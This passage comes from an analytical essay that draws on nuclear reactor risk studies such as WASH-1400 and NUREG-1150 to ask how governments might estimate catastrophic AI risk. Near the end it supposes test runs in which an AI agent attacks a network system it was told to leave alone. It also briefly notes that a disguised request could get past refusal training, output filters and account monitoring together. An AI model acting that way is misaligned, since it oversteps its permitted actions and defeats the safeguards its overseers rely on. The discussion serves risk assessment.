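Khlaaf also sees the lack of a fixed set of uses as an obstacle. A driverless car may be safe on a motorway in clear weather and unsafe in a city. Aviation authorities certify particular aircraft designs and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle. For each use of an AI system, Khlaaf would specify the intended application, users and other conditions, and then assess the risks. She therefore wants more risk assessment, but her approach does not allow for a single figure covering everything a general model might do.

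*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) calls classical PRA a poor fit for AI, citing Khlaaf, and presents the version by Wisakanto and colleagues as a solution. That version's broad bands address the lack of data but not the difference between random and systematic failures, which needs a separate answer.

One answer is that a design error does harm only when something triggers it, and triggers can have a frequency even if the error doesn't. Reactor studies already treat shared defects this way, as common-cause failures. This answer works for accidents in ordinary use but is much weaker for misuse, because an attacker looks for the trigger and repeats whatever works.

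Misuse is a problem for Khlaaf's approach too. A hospital can say what it uses a model for, so an assessor can study that use. But someone who wants to make a weapon chooses the application and will not stay within a developer's written conditions. A public body concerned with catastrophe would still need scenarios like SaferAI's to cover such people.

### Mapping the weak points

Lewis's panel could not say whether WASH-1400's probability of a meltdown was too high or too low, but it wanted the NRC to use the study's method more widely. Where data were inadequate, analysts could still map which failures lead to which others and where the paths meet, which the panel called the topology of accident sequences. The panel told analysts to state the limits of their knowledge "without pressure to quantify (other than bounding) that which is unquantifiable". Bounding means giving only a highest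 and a lowest plausible value, which the panel considered useless when the two are very far apart.

Such a map had already proved useful. Rasmussen's team found that the largest contributor to meltdown risk in one type of reactor was a problem with a check valve, which is meant to let water flow only one way. By 1978 the problem had been dealt with at those reactors. People could see that this valve came first without believing the total. The panel wanted the NRC to set its research and inspection priorities in the same way, and complained that it was doing too little of this. In January 1979 the NRC warned against using the study's absolute values uncritically.

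Forty-eight years after the panel, Jackson and colleagues reached a similar position on AI. They held a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance, where a consensus was emerging that the field should expect to need several risk models rather than one unified model. A model built to show whether a system has crossed a danger threshold may be poor at showing which safeguard works best. Comparing models built on different assumptions also shows which assumptions matter.

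In their workshop write-up, Jackson and colleagues added that agreement between models may matter more for decisions than accuracy. Two models could give very different figures for expected annual damage but both rank safeguard A above B and B above C. A public body could then start with A without settling which figure was right.

### When a ranking survives and when it flips

Whether such a ranking can be trusted depends on how the errors are distributed. Lewis and colleagues describe a calculation that shows this well. Rasmussen's team needed the probability that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction, would all fail. A single rod fails with a probability of about one in 10,000. If the rods fail independently, the chance for all three is 10⁻¹². If one rod failure in a hundred takes the other two with it, the chance is 10⁻⁶. The team treated these values as the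 two extremes and took the geometric mean:

√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹, or 1 in a billion

Lewis and colleagues called the procedure arbitrary. The ordinary average of the same two values is about 500 in a billion.

Now suppose that a relay fault or a valve fault could also stop the reactor from shutting down, with invented probabilities of 50 and 5 in a billion respectively. The table gives chances in a billion, and its total does not subtract overlaps between the causes.

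| Cause of failed shutdown | Original estimate | Every estimate ten times higher | Only the rods recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay fault | 50 | 500 | 50 |
| Valve fault | 5 | 50 | 5 |
| Three rods fail | 1 | 10 | 500 |
| Total | 56 | 560 | 555 |

The original total is about ten times too low in both corrected columns. In one of them the order stays the same, and the plant should repair the relay first. In the other the rods move from last place to first. An error in the total therefore says nothing about whether the ranking is sound. If A ranks above B, the order survives as long as

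(true B / estimated B) ÷ (true A / estimated A) < estimated A / estimated B

The original estimate for the relay was 50 times the estimate for the rods. Correcting the error raised the rods' estimate 500-fold relative to the relay's, which reversed their ranking. The relay would have stayed ahead if that relative change had been less than 50-fold.

If analysts underestimate the number of attackers by the same factor in every scenario, the ranking of the scenarios doesn't change. Errors about dependence can change it. Jackson and colleagues note that AI capabilities tend to rise together, so a model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection. Most current risk models nevertheless treat their quantities as independent. This underestimates the risk from attacks that need several capabilities at once, and the error tends to grow with the number of steps,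 so long and complicated attacks may rank too low. Correcting it is laborious, because five quantities have 10 pairs that might be linked and ten quantities have 45.

Comparing several models will catch such a mistake only if the models don't share it. Two teams that both used the geometric mean for the control rods would have agreed on the order and both been wrong. Jackson and colleagues cite weather forecasting, where analysts combine models and give more weight to those that have predicted well. Nobody can weight models of AI catastrophe that way, because there are no outcomes to compare them with. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking whether a model's order of importance stays stable when different experts supply the inputs, but acknowledge that a stable model may still misrepresent the world.

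The safest way to use a ranking is to look for measures that come first under every plausible set of numbers. In all three columns of the table, an independent backup that caught 99 per cent of failed shutdowns, whatever the cause, would prevent more failures than any single repair. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to choose policies that suit a range of estimates leads to the same kind of measure, although they would not begin with a risk model.

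A ranking of safeguards can't show whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Even the best available safeguard may leave a model too dangerous to release, and an institute that knows only the order of the safeguards can't tell whether it does. Jackson and colleagues accept that setting a threshold may require cautious upper estimates, while choosing between safeguards may need only rough or lower ones.

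### Does the reactor comparison hold?

All of this assumes that people who work on AI can learn from reactor studies. *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study* (2013), a forum post written for a project called "Can we know what to do about AI?", concluded that they can learn little. An early draft of an essay on AI had cited WASH-1400 as a successful prediction because it anticipated details of the accident at Three Mile Island. The post argued that the case had little relevance because many people were already worried about reactor accidents, the subject was highly specialised, and the study made a huge number of small predictions rather than a few striking ones.

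The post also questioned the study's accuracy. WASH-1400 estimated one core damage accident per 20,000 years of reactor operation, but the post counted only 500 reactor-years before Three Mile Island. If the estimate was right, the chance of an accident that early was about 2.5 per cent. A commenter put the worldwide total at 1,000 to 1,500 years, which raises the chance to between 5 and 7 per cent. The post suggested that Three Mile Island was less likely to be a fluke if Chernobyl had the same cause. Other commenters rejected this because the Soviet reactor had no containment building and its operators were running an experiment.

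The objection about small predictions is the most serious of the three. In a study of 21 volumes, someone looking back can always find a sentence that seems to foretell what happened. But in September 1978, six months before Three Mile Island, Lewis and colleagues named upsets in normal running, small losses of coolant and human error as the findings that the NRC was neglecting. All three played a part in the accident, which began with a pump failure and got worse when operators misread the plant's condition. The list was not chosen with hindsight, so it is evidence for the study's ranking, more than for its total.

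The objection that people were already worried no longer holds, because governments now employ people to test AI systems for catastrophic risks. The objection about specialisation is only partly answered. The general technique works in more than one field. Bartel traces fault trees to the aerospace industry, where engineers used them on the Minuteman missile before the nuclear industry adopted them. But the engineering knowledge that Rasmussen's team used to fill in the trees does not transfer to AI, which has no equivalent yet. The record of reactor studies is therefore a better guide to how a government should commission and use an AI risk study than to how accurate that study would be.

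### Where the three views part

People who want an official estimate, people who want none and people who would only rank the weak points disagree about seven things:

- whether an overall estimate with a very wide error band tells officials anything, or only makes ignorance look like knowledge;
- how much a list of scenarios is worth when nobody can show that it is complete, given that a gap may leave a comparison of safeguards intact but makes the total too low;
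- who should do the analysis, since AI companies have a commercial interest in low figures and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect forecasters of leaning towards high ones;
- whether outside reviewers can find the errors in a study that nobody can check against events;
- whether a short public summary helps people question official judgements, or gives them a number without the doubts attached to it;
- whether analysts can revise a study as fast as AI models change;
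- how far the result should bind policy, from triggering a halt to a model's release down to deciding what an institute tests next.

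## Whether an overall number can be trusted

WASH-1400, the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), is the best case for testing how far an overall estimate can be trusted, because critics, the nuclear industry and later analysts all examined the same number. Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year in the executive summary. At that rate, the country could expect one melt every 200 years from the 100 reactors planned for about 1980. The team gave the estimate an error band of a factor of five in each direction, from one in 100,000 to one in 4,000. They had to calculate the estimate rather than base it on a record of accidents, because commercial reactors of these types had run for only about 200 reactor-years, without melting any fuel.

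### Why reviewers thought the band too narrow

Lewis and colleagues could not say whether this estimate was too high or too low. They were certain that its error band was too narrow, but not by how much.

The panel had found some errors that raised the risk estimate and others that lowered it, and could not tell which were larger. Rasmussen's team could not quantify how well operators improvise during an accident, as they had during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and it often chose cautious values for uncertain quantities, as regulators do. Both raised the estimate. The team's weak treatment of common-cause failures lowered it, as did any scenarios the team had missed.

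The band was too narrow partly because the team had little data. It sometimes derived a whole probability distribution from a few data points. It also used failure rates from equipment outside the nuclear industry, which might behave differently in the heat and steam of a reactor accident. And it studied two reactors but applied the results to 98 others without widening the band. One of the two had an automatic pump trip that cut the calculated probability of one kind of meltdown tenfold, and many of the other reactors lacked one.

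The statistics made the overall number less reliable. Rasmussen's team should have carried the uncertainty in each step through to the final result, but it lost some along the way. For example, the highest and lowest estimates for the three control rods differed by a factor of a million, but the team replaced them with a single figure and left the range out of the rest of the calculation. The panel thought some faults didn't matter. The team had fitted nearly all its data to one type of curve, the log-normal, and some of the fits looked bad, but the panel thought they were wrong by a factor of three at most.

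For one part of the study, the panel could compare the estimate with a record. NRC staff had counted one failure of a shutdown system in 659 reactor-years, which a plant in Germany discovered during a test. If a plant tests the system every month, a fault goes unnoticed for about two weeks on average. The chance that the system is out of action when the plant needs it is then

1/659 per year × 2/52 of a year ≈ 0.00006

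or about one in 17,000. This was four to five times the figure in WASH-1400. A single failure is little to go on, but it gave the panel something outside the study to compare with, which it did not have for the total.

The width of the band also affects how many accidents people should expect. WASH-1400 gave medians, values that the true figure is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. The expected number of accidents depends on the mean, which the high end of the band pulls upwards. For a log-normal curve,

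mean = median × exp(σ² / 2), where σ = ln(f) / 1.645

and *f* is the factor between the median and the 95th percentile. With the study's factor of five, the mean is 1.6 times the median, and 100 reactors would have a melt about every 125 years. If the factor were really 50, the mean would be 17 times the median, and they would have one every 12 years. The central estimate of one in 20,000 is the same in both cases. An official who quotes the central figure and treats the band as a technical detail may therefore be leaving out most of the risk.

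EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, argued in reply to the panel that WASH-1400 could be too optimistic by a factor of less than four, and that its mean was most likely 12 times too high. But EPRI also found the study's error band too narrow by a factor of 13. It agreed with the panel that Rasmussen's team had claimed too much precision, though they disagreed about the direction of the error.

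Such uncertainty does not favour either side. In *Nuclear Reactors*, a MacNeil/Lehrer Report broadcast days after the NRC withdrew its endorsement, Lewis said that his review did not make nuclear power less safe than people had thought, only less well understood. But Henry Kendall, a physicist and a founder of the Union of Concerned Scientists, said that with so much uncertainty, nobody could rule out that reactors were unsafe. Both statements fit the panel's findings, so neither man could use the number to settle the argument.

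### Barriers that fail together

Common-cause failures deserve a closer look, because they can change a total more than any other single assumption. Suppose three barriers stand between a fault and a disaster, and each fails once in 100 times. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

Now suppose that a tenth of each barrier's failures have a cause that disables all three. The chance is then about

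1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000

If three barriers each fail one time in 100, and they fail independently, all three will fail together one time in a million. If a shared cause also disables all three at once one time in 1,000, disaster is about 1,000 times more likely, even when each barrier's overall failure rate is still one in 100. A fourth barrier, equally reliable and independent, would cut the first figure to one in 100 million, but adding one would hardly change the second if the shared cause disabled it too. An analyst who tests each barrier separately will find the same failure rate in both cases, and can tell them apart only by looking for shared causes or by observing joint failures, which are rare.

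An AI developer may rely on three safeguards against misuse: training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests, a filter that checks its answers, and staff who look for suspicious accounts. Someone who disguises a request as ordinary research might get past all three. Multiplying their failure rates would then greatly underestimate the risk.

Wrongly assuming independence also distorts estimates of what models can do, because AI capabilities tend to rise together. Suppose a novice needs help with three steps in making a weapon, and analysts think that, for each step, there is a one-in-ten chance the next model will be good enough to help. If the three chances are independent, the probability that the model can help with all three steps is one in 1,000. If a single advance in general ability would bring all three capabilities, the probability is one in ten.

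A Bayesian network can represent such links and show where the assumption about dependence enters the calculation. It doesn't provide the missing data, so somebody still has to estimate a probability for each link, and Jackson and colleagues think experts find it hard to give well-calibrated figures.

### The limit set by experience

People can also estimate the risk from the operating record alone. If the chance of an accident is *p* per reactor-year, the chance of getting through *n* reactor-years without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest value of *p* that the record leaves plausible, at the usual 95 per cent level, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

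(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

By the time of the 1978 review, the largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years. That record showed only that the chance of a core melt was probably below one in 100 per year, a limit 200 times higher than the estimate in WASH-1400. The industry would have needed 60,000 reactor-years without such an accident to bring the limit down to one in 20,000, which would take 100 reactors 600 years. The US Navy had another 2,000 reactor-years, but the panel doubted that they counted because the Navy's reactors were different.

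All the confidence that the risk was far below one in 100 therefore came from the event trees and fault trees. Frank von Hippel, a physicist on the panel, doubted that they could provide it. In a system as complicated as a nuclear plant, many sequences of failures can lead to a meltdown, and some of them are unknown. Each may be very unlikely, but he questioned whether analysts could be highly confident that their combined probability was well below the limit set by experience.

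Other members of the panel were less worried. In the three years since WASH-1400, nobody had found a new accident sequence that doubled or tripled its total. They thought that if important sequences were missing, early signs of them should have begun to appear in the operating record, and the only possible example was Browns Ferry. They expected any missing sequences to raise the total by a small factor at most.

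Von Hippel's doubt is harder to answer for AI. Engineers can use a reactor-year at one plant to learn something about similar plants and about the same plant next year. A year without an AI catastrophe is weaker evidence about the next year if the next year's models can do things that earlier ones could not. Even if every year counted equally, 10 years without a catastrophe would only show that the annual chance was probably below about 26 per cent (3/*n* gives 30 per cent, which is slightly too high for so small an *n*). An estimate of one in 10,000 would then depend almost entirely on the AI risk model behind it.

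### Near misses as a check

Lewis wanted the NRC to study small incidents in reactors as closely as investigators study aircraft accidents, because he thought they would reveal things that theory could not. His panel's recommendation led to a programme that looked for accident precursors, events that would have damaged a core if other safeguards had failed. Plants have many more near misses than meltdowns, so the programme could study risk despite the lack of accidents.

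Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, searched the incident reports that US reactor operators had sent to the regulator between 1969 and 1979. Working for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, they judged 52 events significant. For each event, they took the failures that had happened as given and estimated the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. For example, if a plant loses its normal cooling water and one backup pump, and the last pump fails one time in 100, the event counts as a hundredth of an accident. Three Mile Island counts as one full accident. They then added these chances and divided the total by the reactor-years in the record to get an accident rate.

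The result was between 1.7 and 4.5 core damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, according to an NRC summary. That is 34 to 90 times the WASH-1400 estimate, and the low end is nearly seven times the top of that estimate's error band. Three events contributed heavily to the result: the accident at Three Mile Island, a loss of instruments at Rancho Seco in California, and the fire at Browns Ferry.

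The high figure made the study controversial, as the NRC later acknowledged. There are good reasons not to accept it as the true risk. Three Mile Island dominates it. Using the forum post's rough count of 500 reactor-years, that accident alone contributes two per 1,000 reactor-years. Minarick and Kukielka also estimated failure rates for safety functions from the precursors themselves, so a run of bad events could raise both the number of events and the weight given to each. The figure is also an average over the whole decade, so it includes faults that operators had repaired by the end of the decade.

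The analysts changed their method after criticism. Notes of an NRC meeting show that they planned to use new failure rates for 1980 and 1981, more data on individual plants, and computer models to test how sensitive the results were. Oak Ridge National Laboratory then found a lower average frequency for those two years, although it could not show that every decrease was statistically significant.

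The contractor Science Applications carried out EPRI's study, which found WASH-1400's estimate most likely too high by a factor of 12. It also employed Minarick and Kukielka, who wrote the precursor study (NUREG/CR-2497), and Basin, Erdmann and colleagues, who wrote *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497* (1983). The estimates from EPRI's study and the precursor study are hundreds of times apart. Since the same firm did both, much of the gap must come from the choice between calculating from component failures and counting near misses.

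For the reactors of the 1970s, the precursor results support von Hippel, since they lie much closer to the limit set by experience than to WASH-1400's estimate. They also support the panel's criticism of the error band, even if the true figure was several times lower than Minarick and Kukielka estimated. The NRC (1999) continued the programme but described it as only "a partial check" on the main accident scenarios predicted by PRA. That seems right, because near misses can show that a study has misjudged which failures happen, but using them to calculate an overall figure still requires estimates of what would have happened next.

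### The same two plants in 1990

NUREG-1150 can be compared directly with WASH-1400 because it included Surry and Peach Bottom, the two plants in the earlier study. A committee under Herbert Kouts, which included Rasmussen himself, reviewed NUREG-1150 and compared the two studies' results. The NRC's executive director, Taylor (1990), included the committee's report in a paper to the agency's commissioners, *Final Reports of the NUREG-1150 Review Committees*. The comparison covers only accidents that start inside the plant, because WASH-1400 did not treat external events explicitly.

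| | Surry | Peach Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Median core damage frequency, WASH-1400 | 60 per million reactor-years | 29 per million |
| Median core damage frequency, NUREG-1150 | 23 per million | 1.9 per million |
| Reduction | 2.6-fold | 15-fold |
| 95th percentile divided by median, WASH-1400 | 5.8 | 4.5 |
| 95th percentile divided by median, NUREG-1150 | 5.6 | 6.8 |

Surry's new median is well within a factor of five of the Rasmussen team's, but Peach Bottom's is not. Neither result shows whether the original estimate was right, because the plants had changed. Surry's owners had connected cooling systems between its two reactors so that one could supply the other. At Peach Bottom, two kinds of accident had made up 96 per cent of the old estimate, and the owners had modified the plant to guard against both.

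Some of the agreement at Surry is also a coincidence, because a total can look stable when large changes in opposite directions offset each other. NUREG-1150 included a failure that the earlier study had left out, leaking seals in the main coolant pumps, which made the estimated likelihood of a small loss of coolant ten times higher. Improvements to the plant more than offset this increase, so the total fell.

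Fifteen years of research hardly narrowed the error bands. The NUREG-1150 analysts had much more data on equipment and better computer models, but they also included uncertainties that the earlier team had ignored. If the first band was too narrow, a later band of the same width can be a sign of progress.

The estimates of what happens after core damage changed far more. WASH-1400 assumed that the containment building would always fail eventually. NUREG-1150 found that Surry's would remain intact in 82 per cent of core damage accidents. Tests had shown that its concrete could withstand more pressure, and chemists had realised that iodine would combine with caesium to form a water-soluble compound. At one probability level that Kouts's committee compared, the estimated share of the reactor's iodine that escaped fell 4,000-fold.

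At Surry, the chance of an accident fell by less than a factor of three, while the estimated release fell by a factor of thousands. An AI risk model for a biological attack has a similar structure. Its early steps, such as whether a model answers a technical question correctly, are the easiest to test. Its last step is the number of deaths, which depends on the pathogen, how people behave and how quickly governments respond. If the estimate of deaths could be wrong by a factor of 1,000, measuring the early steps precisely would barely reduce the uncertainty in the total.

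### Asking experts for the missing numbers

NUREG-1150 used expert elicitation where it lacked data and could not rely on a computer model. Reviewers criticised the first, informal attempt, so the study repeated it with a stricter procedure. Specialists in elicitation trained the experts, who then heard presentations on each problem and had several weeks to study it and do their own calculations. Each expert gave a range of values with probabilities in a private session, and wrote down the reasons. The study averaged the answers, weighting every expert equally.

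Kouts's committee preferred expert panels to the usual practice, in which analysts make the judgements themselves and often don't record why. But it found serious problems with the panels. They had too many analysts and too few people with practical engineering experience, and many experts had to produce several thousand numbers each. SaferAI's group later had a milder form of the last problem when it asked each specialist for 50 estimates.

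Averaging the experts' estimates caused trouble when they disagreed completely. At Peach Bottom, about 90 per cent of the calculated deaths came from accidents in which molten fuel burns through the steel shell of the containment. Some members of the panel thought this would almost always happen once the core had melted, and others thought it would almost never happen. If five experts say 95 per cent and five say 5 per cent, the average is 50 per cent, which none of them believes. With seven experts from the first group and three from the second, it would be 68 per cent. The average therefore depends on who is on the panel, and most of Peach Bottom's estimated risk depended on that average.

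Separate teams could give very different estimates even for a single operator action. If a reactor doesn't shut down when it should, the crew has a few minutes to inject a liquid that stops the nuclear reaction. A team from Brookhaven put the chance that the crew at Peach Bottom would fail to do this at 2 per cent. A team from Sandia put the chance at the Grand Gulf plant at 0.01 per cent, 200 times lower. The committee found no major difference between the control rooms to explain this. If anything, it expected the crew at Grand Gulf to do worse, because they had to fetch keys first and had two operators available at the start instead of three. The committee suggested testing such estimates against real emergencies at other plants.

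Some of these disagreements were about facts that an experiment could settle. The experts split into two camps on how badly the pump seals would leak, and Kouts's committee was uneasy that the study had used opinion for something measurable. In such cases, elicitation is more useful for identifying experiments to run than for supplying numbers for the total.

### What AI evidence could supply

A total for AI catastrophe would need numbers from several kinds of evidence. Suppose an analyst multiplies four quantities, as SaferAI's group does for cyberattacks, and knows each to within a factor of five. If the errors are independent and log-normal, they partly cancel, and the product is uncertain by a factor of

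5^√4 = 25

If four estimates are multiplied together and each is off by a factor of 5 in the same direction, the overall number is off by a factor of 5⁴, or 625. The errors will tend to go the same way when one panel supplies all four estimates, because an expert who overestimates AI at one step will probably overestimate it at the next.

Forecasting panels are the only source for some of these quantities, such as how many people will try to make a pathogen, but they are much less useful for the total. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 was eight times the superforecasters'. That gap is wider than the factor of five on either side of WASH-1400's estimate, and it doesn't include disagreement within each group. A public body that used a panel could ask about single steps and publish each group's answers separately,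 so that readers could see how much the total depends on which group's answers are used.

Laboratory trials can replace opinion at some steps. Researchers give one group of novices an AI model and the internet, give another group only the internet, and compare how many complete a piece of laboratory work. This measures uplift directly, but the estimate is imprecise when the task is hard and few people succeed. If five out of 75 people succeed in each group, the 95 per cent interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from about 0.3 to 3.3, so AI might have tripled the success rate or cut it to a third. A trial like this can rule out a hundredfold uplift for the models and participants tested. It can't measure the other quantities in an AI risk model, such as the number of attackers.

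Tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, could provide something like precursor data. An institute might run an agent 100 times in a simulated network and record whether it attacks a system it was told to leave alone. If it never does, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of 3 per cent per run. A company that ran the same agent a million times in similar conditions could still see up to 30,000 attacks. The true limit may be higher, because 100 copies of one model share the same flaws, and the test may not include the conditions that trigger them in real use.

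If the agent attacks in some runs, the institute has the first part of a precursor study. It would also need to know how often real agents face a similar situation and how likely the remaining safeguards are to fail. Minarick and Kukielka could count reactor-years and start from legally required incident reports. Test runs can't replace either, because test designers often set up the runs to provoke the failure.

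None of this evidence can directly confirm a total for catastrophe. But a risk model that produces such a total can also predict more frequent events, such as the number of serious cyberattacks of a given type next year, and people can check whether the results fall within its error bands as often as they should. Two teams could also build models separately and check whether their totals agree within the error bands each claimed. Brookhaven and Sandia show why this comparison is worth making even for a single step. A model that passed both tests would deserve more trust, though mainly for events like those it had predicted.

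An uncertain total is better for showing that a risk is too high than for showing that it is low enough. Suppose a government will accept a one-in-10,000 chance of some catastrophe each year, and the total is uncertain by a factor of 25 in either direction. If the estimate is one in 100, even the low end of the range, one in 2,500, is clearly over the limit. If the estimate is one in 100,000, the high end is one in 4,000, so the government can't be confident that the risk is acceptable. WASH-1400 was useful for showing that a risk was higher than the AEC had believed. Even if its estimate was 12 times too high, as the industry said, the corrected figure would still have been about four times the AEC's one in a million. Showing that a risk is low enough would require an estimate far below the limit and a good reason to trust an estimate that low. Von Hippel doubted that PRA could give that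 kind of confidence.

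## Accident scenarios that a study leaves out

A reactor study's total risk estimate covers only the accidents it lists. Lewis and colleagues accepted that nobody can make such a list mathematically complete. They thought the practical test was whether analysts could show, with reasonable assurance, that the accidents they left out added only a little to the risk. They counted an omission as significant if including it would at least double the total.

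A study can fail this test if its analysts never think of an important accident sequence or drop one too soon. Rasmussen's team started with an enormous number of possible sequences and kept relatively few. The team said that the dropped sequences, even taken together, added little to the risk. The panel had no reason to doubt this but had not checked it.

The panel found a weakness in how the team chose event trees. The team kept a tree only if ordinary analysis gave it an appreciable chance of ending in a meltdown. This rule excludes a sequence that needs four separate faults, because it looks negligible. But the sequence might matter if a single earthquake could cause all four faults.

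### What WASH-1400 dismissed

WASH-1400 concluded that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added negligible risk, but the panel wasn't convinced that this was true of any of the three.

The team reasoned that severe earthquakes are rare at any given site and that engineers design plants to withstand them. It assumed that at least two safety systems would have to fail before the core melted, but it forgot to allow for the number of possible pairs. Eight systems, for example, make 28 pairs. It also estimated the chance of a double failure with the same geometric mean it had used for the control rods, although an earthquake shakes the whole plant at once. Hsieh and Okrent, two researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, allowed for mistakes in design and construction and concluded in 1976 that earthquakes might contribute significantly to the risk.

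WASH-1400 left out sabotage, an omission the panel called "deliberate, and proper" because nobody could estimate the probability of sabotage with any confidence. WASH-1400 did argue that sabotage should do no more harm than the worst accidents, whose consequences it had already calculated. That argument doesn't carry over to AI, because no study of accidents gives an upper limit on the harm that deliberate misuse could do. Analysts of AI risk who left out malicious people because their behaviour is hard to predict would omit much of the subject.

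Other gaps came from the method. Fault trees rely on records of how often components fail, and a design defect may not appear in those records until it causes an accident. The panel's examples included a DC-10 airliner whose baggage door failed, after which the floor above buckled. People saw only then that the aircraft's hydraulic lines ran along that floor. Reactors had defects too. The NRC told Congress in 1977 that emergency pumps at Surry, one of the two plants in WASH-1400, had less pressure at their inlets than the manufacturer specified.

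### The fire at Browns Ferry

On 22 March 1975, between the draft and the final version of WASH-1400, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant used a candle to look for air leaks where cables passed through a wall. The flame ignited the foam around the cables, and the fire disabled several safety systems that should have been independent, partly because the plant had broken the rules for keeping their cables apart.

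The reactor shut down but kept boiling away its cooling water. To replace the water, the operators had to keep the pressure low by opening relief valves. Seven of the 11 valves failed early in the fire, and the other four failed after five and a half hours. The only pump still adding water then was meant for moving the control rods and was too weak to replace the lost water for long, but the staff repaired the valves in time.

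Rasmussen's team analysed the fire in an appendix to the final version and put the chance that it would have led to a meltdown at one in 300. The panel objected to how the team had worked this out. For the last four valves, the team had assumed

P(failure within t hours) = 1 − e^(−t/5.5)

which gives a 63 per cent chance that they would have failed in less than the five and a half hours they actually lasted. In fact they failed because they ran on compressed air and had used up their supply. By the same formula, the panel observed, a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank has about one chance in seven of going 500 on the next.

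Even in the final version, fire did not stand out as an important way for an accident to start. The panel was cautious about blaming the team for this, because when many rare events are possible, one of them is likely to happen eventually. If a study omits 1,000 kinds of accident, each with a chance of one in 100,000 a year, one of them will happen about once a century. A single surprise is therefore weak evidence about whether analysts should have listed that particular accident.

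NUREG-1150, a later study, gave better evidence. It estimated that fires would damage the core at Peach Bottom about 20 times per million reactor-years, more than four times its figure for pipe breaks, power losses and other such faults combined. Fire ranked so high partly because the owners had reduced the other risks. Even so, a study that kept to WASH-1400's list of accidents would have missed most of the remaining risk of core damage.

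### Bounds, cutoffs and stated exclusions

Lewis's panel didn't think analysts could list every common-cause failure, so it recommended dealing with the events that start them. It named eight groups of these events, including fires, earthquakes, floods, storms and human error. If a plant has an adequate defence against each group, and analysts can put an upper limit on the remaining risk, they don't need to trace everything that might follow.

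The NRC used a study of aircraft crashes to require that plants stand far enough from airports. If an aircraft hits a plant less than once in ten million years, then all the accidents such a crash could cause, including ones nobody has imagined, must together happen less than once in ten million years. An AI company can similarly limit every kind of misuse by outside users at once by keeping a dangerous model away from them. This limit holds only while outsiders can't get the model, so analysts would still have to estimate the chance that somebody steals it.

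A frequency cutoff is easier to apply but gives less protection. SOARCA generally kept a group of accident sequences if its estimated frequency of core damage was at least once in a million reactor-years. For accidents in which radioactivity bypasses the containment building, SOARCA lowered the limit to once in ten million because such accidents can do more harm. It also kept a fast-developing blackout at Peach Bottom, although its frequency was below the limit.

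Sequences discarded by a cutoff can add up. If the cutoff is one per million reactor-years, forty sequences at half that frequency total 20 per million, more than the core damage frequency of the average US plant in 2005. The result also depends on how analysts group sequences. A pipe break with a frequency of three per million stays in the study, but if they divide it into ten breaks at different places, all ten may fall below the cutoff.

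The NRC asked Kouts's committee, which reviewed NUREG-1150, whether low-frequency cutoffs were appropriate. In the report that Taylor sent to the commissioners, the committee discussed cutoffs for infrequent accident sequences separately from cutoffs for low risks. The two differ because an infrequent sequence can still account for much of the expected harm. In a study of AI catastrophe, a cutoff based on frequency alone could remove the scenarios the study was meant to examine, because the worst outcomes may be the least likely.

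Analysts can also state what they have excluded. SOARCA left out sabotage, accidents during shutdown, stored spent fuel, and accidents at several reactors at once. The last omission looked like a serious gap after a tsunami led to three meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan in 2011. Jackson and colleagues likewise limit their discussion of AI to catastrophic misuse and some kinds of loss of control. Stating these exclusions is honest, but readers still can't tell how much risk the excluded scenarios carry.

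### What plant studies assumed away

In 1988 the NRC required every US nuclear plant owner to look for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident, and all of them chose to do a PRA. *Failing the Grade* (Lochbaum 2000), a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, compared the assumptions in these studies with what had happened at the plants.

| Assumption in the plant studies | Lochbaum's evidence against it |
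|---|---|
| Plants meet every safety requirement | Owners reported 1,473 violations in 1997 |
| Design and construction are sound | Owners reported 3,540 design errors from 1985 to 1994, almost one a day |
| Equipment doesn't deteriorate with age | A pipe worn thin at a Virginia plant burst in 1986 and killed four workers |
| The reactor vessel never fails | Yankee Rowe in Massachusetts closed in 1992 because its vessel had become brittle |
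| Workers make few serious mistakes | Human performance accounted for 5 to 8 per cent of the risk in the studies, but over 90 per cent of the importance of 20 real incidents |
| Only damage to the core is dangerous | An accident in a spent fuel pool could kill tens of thousands of people |

Lochbaum argued that each assumption made the estimated risk too low, in some cases by a factor of 100. In one of his examples, a study of the spent fuel pool at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania assumed that workers would act as soon as the water reached 125 degrees Fahrenheit. He and another engineer pointed out that the workers had no instrument to measure the temperature, but the NRC kept the assumption.

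Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A count of violations doesn't measure how much each one added to the risk. Failure rates from working plants already include some effects of age and poor maintenance. Something had gone wrong in all 20 incidents, so the share of human error in them isn't directly comparable with its share in a whole study.

The criticism that the studies leave out design errors is harder to answer, because a pump can pass every routine test and still fail in the steam and heat of an accident. Lochbaum raised this criticism at an NRC meeting in January 1999. Ashok Thadani, the agency's director of research, agreed that the studies didn't deal with design failures and called this "a recognized weakness". He added that a plant either has a design problem or doesn't, so analysts can't treat it as random.

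Thadani's reply doesn't justify leaving such errors out. A probability, as Kaplan and Garrick define it, can express how confident someone is about a fact that is already settled but unknown. Analysts could use the thousands of reported errors to estimate how many serious ones remained undiscovered. Hsieh and Okrent had allowed for design errors in their earthquake study more than 20 years earlier.

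In a 1998 guide that Lochbaum quotes, the NRC conceded that limits on what a study covers leave the true risk uncertain, and that the size of the omitted risk is difficult or even impossible to estimate.

### When the analysis itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, proposed a way of allowing for such gaps. Let X be the accident and A the event that the analysis is sound. Then

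P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

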